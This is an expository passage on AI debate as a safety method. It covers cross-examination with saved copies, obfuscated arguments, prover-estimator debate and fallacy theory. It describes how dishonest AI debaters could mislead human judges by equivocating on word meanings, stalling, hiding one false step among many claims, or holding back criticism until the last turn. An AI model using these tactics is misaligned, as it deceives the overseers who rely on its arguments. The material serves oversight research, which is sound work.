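Closer reading would not solve the problem. In the interview, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw, and the listener cannot tell which flaw to look into.

### Forcing a reply to each objection

Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with the rounds of claims and objections described earlier. Both debaters write at the same time, with 250 characters for an argument and another 250 for objections. Alice can no longer ignore an objection or say that she doesn't understand it, because she has to accept or challenge it.

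The team used "recursion" to mean narrowing the debate to one challenged objection, and they limited how many times this could happen. The judge mostly reads the final round, which should concern a very narrow claim, and no longer has to remember every question a debater left unanswered.

These rules turn a failure to answer into a visible choice, and a debater who makes the wrong choice can lose the debate. But they also made equivocation easier. When the debate moves to a narrow claim, it loses much of the context that fixed the meaning of the claim's words, so a dishonest debater can give them whichever meaning best suits the current round.

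### Two readings of "displacement"

A judge cannot rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues found that seemingly simple phrases had several reasonable meanings, and that the result of a debate could depend on which meaning a debater intended. Nobody can define every term in 250 characters, especially when the judge does not know the subject.

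Their main example is an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the underwater volume of the ice alone or of the ice and air together.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the air weighs almost nothing. To float, the iceberg has to displace 90 litres of water. At first, 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The water level in the tub does not change.

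| What "displacement" means | Before the air escapes | After | Does displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water level rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 80 litres | 90 litres | Yes | No |
| Ice and air | 90 litres | 90 litres | No | Yes |

The whole argument fails under either meaning, but Alice can defend each half separately. If Bob denies that displacement increases, she says she meant the ice. If he denies that the water spills over, she relies on the meaning that includes the air. A judge who sees only one of these exchanges may find her reply reasonable.

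Bob can point out the switch, but the explanation Barnes and colleagues suggest takes about 220 characters, and they found that such explanations did not work reliably. He can also ask Alice what she means before choosing which half to attack. This is enough when a term has two possible meanings, but not when it has too many to rule out in the space available. Even in this example, "displacement" could refer to the air the iceberg displaces as well as the water, and "weight" has two meanings because air slightly buoys up the ice.

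### Cross-examination

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made a statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the claim Alice now has to defend. Barnes and colleagues allowed 200 characters for a question and 200 for the answer. The judge does not see the questioning, but Bob can later quote an exchange in his argument.

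Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was impractical because an opponent could always find a question the list did not cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later information. As Barnes explained it to Filan, a statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

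In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the saved copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the copy says it includes the air, Barnes and colleagues would have Bob attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. He could also object that the total displacement stays at 90 litres. Bob has to ask first so that he can attack the half of the argument that the answer makes false.

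### Counting primes up to 20

Another of their examples uses prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but Alice says there are nine. Bob objects, and the next round is about her claim that five primes are no greater than 10, when only four are. She says there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. This counts 5 twice, which is easy to miss because "between" can include or exclude the endpoints.

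Bob asks the saved copy what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of greater than, less than and equal to. The copy can respond in three main ways:

- **It excludes 5.** The range then contains only one prime, which is 7, so Bob challenges the claim that it contains two. The judge can check the five numbers from 6 to 10.
- **It includes 5.** The range then contains two primes, but it overlaps with the range from 0 to 5. Bob challenges the step of adding three and two, because 5 is in both groups.
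- **It refuses to say.** Bob rephrases the question to deal with any reasonable complaint about its wording. If the copy still refuses, he shows the judge the exchange as evidence that Alice is being evasive.

Alice's ambiguity was not itself a losing move, but she now has to make a false claim, use an invalid step or refuse a simple question. An honest debater who had used "between" carelessly could answer the question without damaging the argument, because it would still work under the meaning they intended. A judge can therefore use cross-examination to tell harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that an argument depends on.

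The copy might also answer at random, sometimes including 5 and sometimes not. Bob can ask the same question about ten times, using a fresh copy each time. If the two answers are equally likely, Bob has a 99.8% chance of getting both in ten attempts, and he can then show the judge the contradiction. If the copy excludes 5 in 90% of its answers, the chance falls to 65%, but Bob can then plan his attack around the usual answer.

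### The theory behind saved copies

Ambiguity is a problem in the mathematical model of debate too. Suppose Alice lies about the result of an enormous computation whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read. She describes the state at the start, halfway through and at the end. Her opponent, Bob, needs to know which half contains the false step. At first he can find out by asking about a single digit of the middle state. After that half is split in turn, the judge has only a vague description of each of the three states. Each description fits a huge number of precise states, so Bob can no longer locate the error with a reasonable number of questions.

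With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start for any digit of any state. If the copy answers consistently, Alice has in effect committed herself to the whole computation, and Bob can trace the error to a single step that the judge can check. If Alice then changes a digit, Bob can question the copy again and show the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues say this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

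The result relies on two strong assumptions, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes hoped to meet the second by running both debaters on one model that shares its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If Bob knows that an argument is wrong somewhere but cannot work out where, forcing Alice to commit to it does not help him.

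Cross-examination resembles a multi-prover interactive proof, in which a verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes this setup as letting the verifier cross-examine the provers. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) warns that in practice the verifier cannot check whether a prover has memory or whether two provers are independent. Developers who run the debaters themselves have an advantage because they can control what text each copy receives, but a copy may still guess from the question which claim Bob suspects.

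### Charging for delay

Requiring Alice to reply does not stop her from wasting time. She can still force a draw by steering the debate into pointless questions, and she can pick the same question whenever she has control. Barnes told Filan that a draw is nearly as bad as a dishonest win, because a method that usually ends in draws is useless.

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) tried an instruction that told language models to review the debate, avoid restating any earlier point even in different words, and add something new on every turn. Penalising debaters who break this rule could hurt Bob more than Alice. He might need to repeat one decisive objection that she refuses to address, while she could keep inventing new distractions.

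With recursion payments, the judge does not have to decide whether a question is a distraction. A debater pays a small charge to choose the next question and can recover the charge by exposing an error. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater pays and chooses. If both are, a random draw decides which one pays and chooses.

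A penalty for each choice deters stalling only if the debate can last long enough. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a player loses 0.05 points for each choice they make. Bob has to choose four times to expose the flaw, and Alice's choices delay him without undoing his progress. With no limit on the number of rounds, he needs eight rounds on average, and Alice loses about 0.20 points in penalties as well as losing the debate. If an unfinished debate is declared a draw after six rounds, however, Bob gets his four choices only 34% of the time. Stalling is then worthwhile for Alice, because it turns a certain loss into a 66% chance of a draw for a penalty of at most 0.30 points.

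Deducting more points per question would discourage Alice, but also Bob, who may need to ask several questions before he can prove anything. If he is unsure where the flaw is, he may run out of points before finding it. The deduction favours honest debaters to the extent that they know which questions will reveal an error.

Debaters can also stall by holding back their best argument. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes AI critics that learned to save their most valuable criticism for the last turn, when nobody could reply. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. A commenter on the post, who works on AI debate, suggested allowing an argument only in the first speech or in direct response to something new. The commenter also suggested recursion payments, which would let the other side buy another round to reply.

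A weak objection does not prove that a debater is stalling, however. Under the 2019 rules, the last dispute decides the whole debate, so a debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. This is true of honest debaters as well as dishonest ones.

### When questioning traps the honest debater

Cross-examination can lead a judge to penalise an honest debater. The 2019 rules let the questioner ask the same thing about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If a copy of an honest debater misunderstands the question 2% of the time, ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one odd answer, which a dishonest questioner could present as the debater's real position. If only one answer was odd, showing the judge all ten would reveal that the other nine agreed.

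A reader commenting on the work of Barnes and colleagues worried about questions so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would answer them differently, such as elaborate versions of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The difference would prove nothing about the debate, so a fair rule would penalise a contradiction only if part of the argument depended on it.

Sometimes refusing to say yes or no is the right response. If Bob asks Alice whether claim C is true, she may reply that the question frames the issue wrongly. Barnes and colleagues would not make her lose for this, but if she later relies on C, Bob can quote her reply against her. This penalty does not harm an honest debater who really does reject the question, but it keeps an evasive debater from relying on a claim she may need.

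### Debaters who commit to nothing

An evasive debater could still try to answer every question so vaguely that no answer contradicts another or exposes a false step. Barnes and colleagues expected this to be difficult, because advancing an argument requires specific claims, but they thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination. Vagueness is most dangerous when the judge already favours the wrong answer, because the debater defending it may then need only a draw in the argument to win.

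Training may also be unstable. Alice wants her answers to surprise Bob, but also wants all her copies to give the same answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. Their opponents can work out and beat any method they use to settle on a move. If they choose at random, they will often fail to match. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium. If so, training could keep changing the debaters' tactics without settling on honest ones.

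### Cross-examining people

Human debaters can't be saved and copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for saved copies in their debates. In one, good-faith backtracking, Bob asks Alice about an earlier statement and tells her if her answer surprises him. If it does, they return to the round in which she made the statement, she confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there. Once they finish a debate without going back, each has been able to predict the other's answers, as if both had committed to them in advance. The method relies on cooperation, because a debater who expected to lose could keep going back forever.

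The second method uses teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If Bob thinks Alice has changed her meaning to suit the debate, he can challenge her answer. Her partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins.

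Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method, and a reader pointed out a serious flaw. If Alice is honest and the answers match, Bob's partner still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A dishonest debater with a 20% chance of winning could raise that chance to 50% with a baseless challenge. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a challenge would improve the odds of any debater whose chance of winning was below 50%.

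Another commenter suggested restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and letting the challenger win only if the two answers differed. An honest pair who gave the same answer would then be safe. But a dishonest pair could agree to say yes to everything, so a further proposal was to randomly negate the question for one of them. For example, one partner might be asked whether the animal is a dog, and the other whether it is not a dog.

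### Related tests with language models

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate, asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and feeding the answer back into the main debate. The paper notes that early debate experiments concentrated on QuALITY, a reading test in which the judge sees only short verified quotations from a hidden text. These experiments test whether debaters can help a judge who lacks information, which is a different problem from stopping a debater who keeps changing what a word means.

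*Cross-Examiner* (2025) tests language models for consistency more directly. After a model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its answer, the system extracts simple facts from the explanation, looks for patterns among them, and writes yes-or-no questions with the answers a consistent model should give. A checker then compares these with the model's actual answers. The method could supply useful questions for a debate, but it has no opponent who chooses which claim to attack based on each reply, and a model that was consistently wrong would still pass.

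In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either of two GPT-4o debaters or ask for clarification over three rounds. Debate outperformed a single adviser by 10% overall, but the comparison does not show how much the questions contributed. The debaters answered them knowing what both sides had already said, so they could still choose whichever meaning suited them at the time, as the dishonest debaters at OpenAI had done.

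*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* uses "cross-examination" for a different, purely theoretical protocol. One debater states a probability for each step of a computation, and the other can stop the debate and have the judge test the latest probability. Because the judge has to allow for some error, a debater can shift every probability slightly in the same direction without losing. The paper proposes comparing probabilities over several consecutive rounds, which makes a persistent bias easier to detect but gives the judge more work. A similar comparison might help with small shifts in a word's meaning, but the judge would first need a way to measure them.

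## Arguments whose flaw cannot be located

Cross-examination can establish what Alice's words mean, but she can still mislead the judge with clear, true statements. Suppose the question is which of two hospitals is safer for a certain operation.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among mild cases | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Deaths among severe cases | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
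| Deaths among all patients | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

Hospital B has the lower death rate for both mild and severe cases. Alice nevertheless says that hospital A is safer, and supports this with three true claims: each hospital treated 1,000 patients, 38 died at A, and 91 died at B. If the rules require Bob to dispute one of these claims, he loses whichever he picks.

### Disputing what the claims support

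The OpenAI team's 2019 rules already let debaters object to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a later version, in which every argument includes an extra question that debaters can dispute: given everything said in this round, which answer is better? Bob can now accept all three figures and dispute the conclusion by pointing out that hospital B took nine times as many severe cases. The next round is about whether that difference matters.

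This remedy doesn't require a definition of misleading framing. Alice loses because she cannot defend the step from her figures to her answer, while an honest debater whose figures support the answer can defend that step. But Bob still has to see what is wrong with Alice's step and explain it to the judge.

Sometimes Bob knows only that Alice's claims cannot all be true. Suppose she relies on two claims that together contradict something he is sure of, and he has no idea which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. The OpenAI team therefore let debaters make their estimates depend on earlier claims. Bob can then state his objection exactly without knowing which claim is false, by saying that the first has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, the second has no chance.

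### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument puts Bob in this position on a much larger scale. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, and a few faulty steps make the argument invalid. But neither knows where those steps are, and the argument is so large that a simple search would probably miss them. Bob can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge cannot simply reject arguments of this kind, because an honest argument can also be long, and a few errors might be enough to ruin it. Alice can then say that it contains an error she cannot find. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls reliable and the other calls flawed. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

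Bob could break the tie by convincing the judge that Alice would have found an error in his argument if there were one. But that may not be true, or Bob may not know whether it is. Even if he does know, it may be only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate.

Most of the rules discussed so far penalise a faulty step that someone can point to. When nobody can locate the faulty step, a rule would have to penalise some other feature of the argument that the judge can see.

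### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Bob says it does, because a well-known test identifies it as composite. He supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and if the lemma is true, the test never wrongly identifies a number as composite.

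Alice says the number has none. She claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she can restrict her claims to that range, and exactly one of them is then false.

Bob doesn't know which half of the range contains the factor. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,000 rounds, but nobody knows an efficient way to do this. If he guesses, his chance of choosing correctly in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million. Alice can say that one of the steps in Bob's proof is wrong, but she doesn't know which.

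Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The absence of any known error would then support his proof but not Alice's argument, and judges could learn to reject arguments like hers. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about subjects where honest and dishonest arguments look alike. They note that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

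### Building an argument with one false part

A construction from formal logic shows how to hide a single error among any number of claims. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can check. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So claim 1 is false if A is false, and claim 2 is false if A is true. Exactly one of the claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which.

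Alice can split both claims again using two more uncheckable propositions, B and C. With an arrow for "if … then", her claims become:

- **1.1:** B → A
- **1.2:** (B → A) → A
- **2.1:** C → (A → F)
- **2.2:** (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove claim 2. Exactly one of the four is false:

| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
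| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |

After k rounds of splitting, Alice has 2^k claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 2^k chance of finding the false one, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

The bare construction would not fool anyone. If F is "91 is prime" and A is "some distant digit of pi is even", claim 2 is that 91 is prime if that digit is even. Barnes and Christiano therefore give a recipe that uses relevant claims. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats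 the process for each of these arguments. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or can assume so many false claims that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

As far as the OpenAI team could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every step. But the evidence is informal, because Barnes told a reader that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

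### Rules that might catch obfuscation

Penalising length would also hurt honest debaters, because their arguments are long too. The OpenAI team wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. One already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The other had more than 20, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. In the RSA-2048 debate, a length penalty would hurt Bob first, because he needs a proof while Alice can open with two short sentences.

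The judge could instead penalise arguments that need many premises to be true at once. But the honest physics arguments often had this form too, since an error in any one of many steps could undermine them. In one honest example, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

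A rule against claiming that an argument has a flaw without identifying it would punish Bob in the RSA-2048 debate, even though he is right that Alice's argument has a flaw. Without the rule, Alice can make the same claim about any long argument Bob gives. The judge must decide which debater carries the burden of proof, and either choice makes some honest debaters lose.

A judge could also require debaters to give the reasons that actually convinced them. An obfuscated argument differs from how its author reached the answer, but an honest argument may too. An expert often relies on intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, so the expert has to build a longer argument for the judge.

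A reader suggested letting Bob start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected Bob's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. This is possible when the argument is small enough, or when it would fail only if many of its steps were wrong. They believed that arguments of either kind cannot justify many important decisions. Later researchers have mostly accepted these limits and designed protocols that keep debaters within them.

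### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), one debater, Alice, has to write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge decides the debate by checking only that step.

Alice can't use her argument about RSA-2048 under this protocol because she would have to list more than 10^300 possible factors. But Bob can write out a proof that the number is composite. If Alice writes out a complete argument with a false step, Bob can find that step by reading the argument.

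"Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power. The honest debater needs only slightly more than solving the problem without a judge would take, and can still win against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

People may disagree about individual steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study because its method was flawed. She has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three in four. If Bob challenges the estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

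This version works well only if small errors in these estimates have a small effect on the result. The paper measures this effect with a number K. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. An average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers meets this condition because one wrong answer hardly changes it, but a result that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because one wrong answer reverses it. The number of human judgements grows with K², and the constants in the proof are so large that the published protocol uses millions of judgements even when K is 1.

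The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out a complete argument. A debater defending a large computer program would have to document how every part works, including parts that nobody disputes. Debaters cannot use the protocol to defend an answer that has no explanation short enough to write out. As under the first-falsehood rule, an honest debater can also lose the debate over one slip, though the theory assumes that honest debaters do not slip.

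### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, may be honest or dishonest, and she can leave most of her argument unwritten. Bob, the estimator, never has to say which step is wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
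2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim.

Alice scores by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose he first gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, and she said this was too high. If his estimates for the sub-claims imply only 60%, she gains 0.3 points on average, multiplied by a weight that increases each round. Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, the human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

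Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 sub-claims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This fits his view that her answer is wrong, so she cannot show that he is inconsistent. If she picks a sub-claim and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, before weighting, so her average gain is zero.

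Bob no longer needs to find the flaw, but this puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and Alice needs every one of them. Bob can give the same estimates, and each will be wrong by only 0.01, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any one of them, even though together they imply that her correct answer is wrong.

### Stability

Alice can avoid this problem if her argument would survive some mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. This bound must hold however the errors depend on one another. If ρ is low, a small chance of error in each sub-claim leaves only a small chance that the conclusion is wrong.

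Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 40 out of 60 did. Overturning the majority would take errors in ten of the 40. In the worst case, ten of the 40, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each supporting study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority claim supported by 40 of 60 studies | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
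| A majority claim supported by 50 of 99 papers | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 99 necessary steps | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

The 60 studies and the 99-step proof both contain many claims, so a penalty on length would affect them about equally. Stability distinguishes them by how many errors each can contain before its conclusion fails.

If Alice can answer all her sub-claims correctly and her argument is stable, she averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points against any opponent, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her to about 90% of that score, plus a small error, whether or not her argument is stable. Under this rule, an honest prover with an unstable argument may therefore lose, but instability does not help a dishonest prover win.

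The difference in score can be very small. With ρ at 4 and five splits, the honest prover's guaranteed average is 1 in 4,096 points. Detecting such a difference in training would take many debates, though far fewer than if Bob had to guess which of many sub-claims contained the error.

Another practical limit is that Bob has to estimate every combination of true and false sub-claims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so the protocol could not handle 60 studies in one step. The proof that Bob has a good strategy also relies on correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find that strategy some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can keep up with her.

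They suggest that stable arguments may be common in empirical science, where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but not in mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. Debaters might therefore have to give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. When arguing for a computer program, Alice could supply enough overlapping tests that her case does not depend on any single one.

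The definition of stability was corrected after three additional authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper. The July 2026 version measures errors in each sub-claim's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on other sub-claims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving stressed that the prover must know the answers to its own sub-claims, because otherwise a mathematical trick could generate plenty of independent evidence for any claim and make it look stable. Buhl and colleagues likewise list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

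### Making sensitivity a losing move

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes instability a defect that Bob can prove. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply her original claim, or she loses at once. Bob then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses, even if everything she said is true. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debaters continue with that one. A human checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

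If Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support her, Bob picks one of the 40 at random. If at most 30 studies actually support her, at least ten of the 40 must be misreported, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim. For other kinds of argument, he can use a standard calculation to work out how often to pick each sub-claim. His chance of picking a false one is always at least 1/ρ, and over d rounds his chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ^d.

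Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average as in prover-estimator debate. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom of an argument that splits into 60 claims at each step would take 216,000 judgements.

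These figures assume that the human judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects or accepts 1% of the final claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates, so Bob could not treat a single loss as proof that she was wrong. He would have to look at how often she loses, which would be about 1% of debates if she is honest and about 2.5% if she is dishonest and caught as rarely as the guarantee allows.

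A limit on ρ alone would not stop the logical construction described above. Each split produces only two necessary claims, so ρ is 2, but after ten splits Bob's chance of finding the false claim is again 1 in 1,024. Debates therefore need a limit on the number of rounds as well as on the sensitivity of each step, and honest debaters may have to leave out a sensitive argument or find a less sensitive one.

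The paper proves that any protocol of this kind needs at least about ρ^d human judgements to find the flaw reliably, however it chooses its questions, if it can only ask people questions and read their answers. Using fewer judgements would require more information about how people make them, or a protocol that exploits the limits on what Alice can compute.

The protocol also assumes that everyone has agreed on how the sub-claims combine to support the conclusion. In the hospital example, Alice's figures are all true, so Bob would find nothing wrong by sampling them. The judge must first reject the idea that the hospital with fewer deaths is always safer.

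### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions from the QuALITY reading test and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models judged the final claims by majority vote. The estimator learned after every batch of debates, and the prover after every fifth batch.

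Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

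Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not train models to be honest in practice, and they consider the problem structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the models struggled to break questions into sensible parts. The estimator also learned from the correct answers to sub-claims rather than from the protocol's own scoring, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not test arguments with hidden flaws.

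According to Irving, experiments since the original debate paper have generally been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hopes to see more debates with human participants and new sets of questions designed to produce such arguments.

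## Fallacies as grounds for a penalty

Many bad arguments are short and follow familiar patterns, so a judge can examine them without searching thousands of steps for an error. Suppose Alice says that hospital A is safer because a doctor on a popular television programme recommends it. Textbooks list this mistake, a fallacious appeal to authority, alongside dozens of similar ones. A judge would need more than these lists to decide what to penalise, because theorists disagree about what makes an argument fallacious, and many sound arguments have the same form as fallacious ones.

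### Four accounts of fallacy

People often use "fallacy" for any popular false belief. Scholars mostly prefer to use it for a deceptively bad argument, as Hansen explains in *Fallacies* (2024). The philosopher Douglas Walton defined a fallacy as an argument that seems correct but is not. He was echoing the logician Irving Copi, according to Hansen's *Notes to Fallacies* (2024).

This definition gives a judge little help, because whether an argument seems correct depends on who reads it, and the definition doesn't explain what makes an argument bad. *Reductionism in Fallacy Theory* (1998) attributes the shortage of exact criteria for fallacies partly to a shortage of exact criteria for good arguments.

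Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument from the University of Amsterdam, defines a fallacy as a breach of a rule of discussion. *Rules for Critical Discussion* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 2005) sets out ten such rules for people trying to resolve a difference of opinion. Alice breaks the rule that a speaker must apply an accepted form of argument correctly.

Charles Hamblin tried to revive fallacies as a way of understanding ordinary argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. In his book *Fallacies* (1970), each speaker in a dialogue has a "commitment store", a record of what they have asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. A fallacy is a move that the dialogue's rules forbid, given those records. If Alice dismissed Bob's expert on the grounds that appearing on television proves nothing, her own later appeal to a television doctor conflicts with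 her record.

A judge can apply Hamblin's account to AI debate using only the transcript, because a speaker is committed to what they have said whether or not they believe it. However, a debater can be wrong throughout and still be consistent.

Walton also developed an account based on argument schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions that a good argument of that kind can answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, the judge should ask whether the person is a genuine expert in the relevant field and is speaking within their competence. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an argument about climate change that is sound if it cites a climatologist but fallacious if it cites a talk-show host.

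On Walton's account, the form of Alice's argument is not the problem. If a surgeon who had audited both hospitals recommended A, the same form would give the judge a good reason to believe her. To tell the two cases apart, the judge has to know something about the doctor that the transcript may not contain.

### Rules for people who want to agree

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote their rules for partners who are willing to resolve their disagreement rationally, as ICAR, a French research laboratory, notes in its account of the theory. AI debaters assigned to opposite sides may not share that aim. Most of the rules still make sense for them, but some depend on both sides trying to settle the question.

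| Rule | What it requires | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Let the other side state and question any view | Yes |
| Burden of proof | Defend your view when asked | Yes |
| Standpoint | Attack the view your opponent really stated | Yes |
| Relevance | Use only arguments that bear on that view | Yes |
| Unstated premises | Take responsibility for what you leave implicit | Yes |
| Starting point | Argue from premises the other side accepts | Only if the judge can settle disputes about premises |
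| Argument scheme | Apply an accepted form of argument correctly | Yes, if the judge can check |
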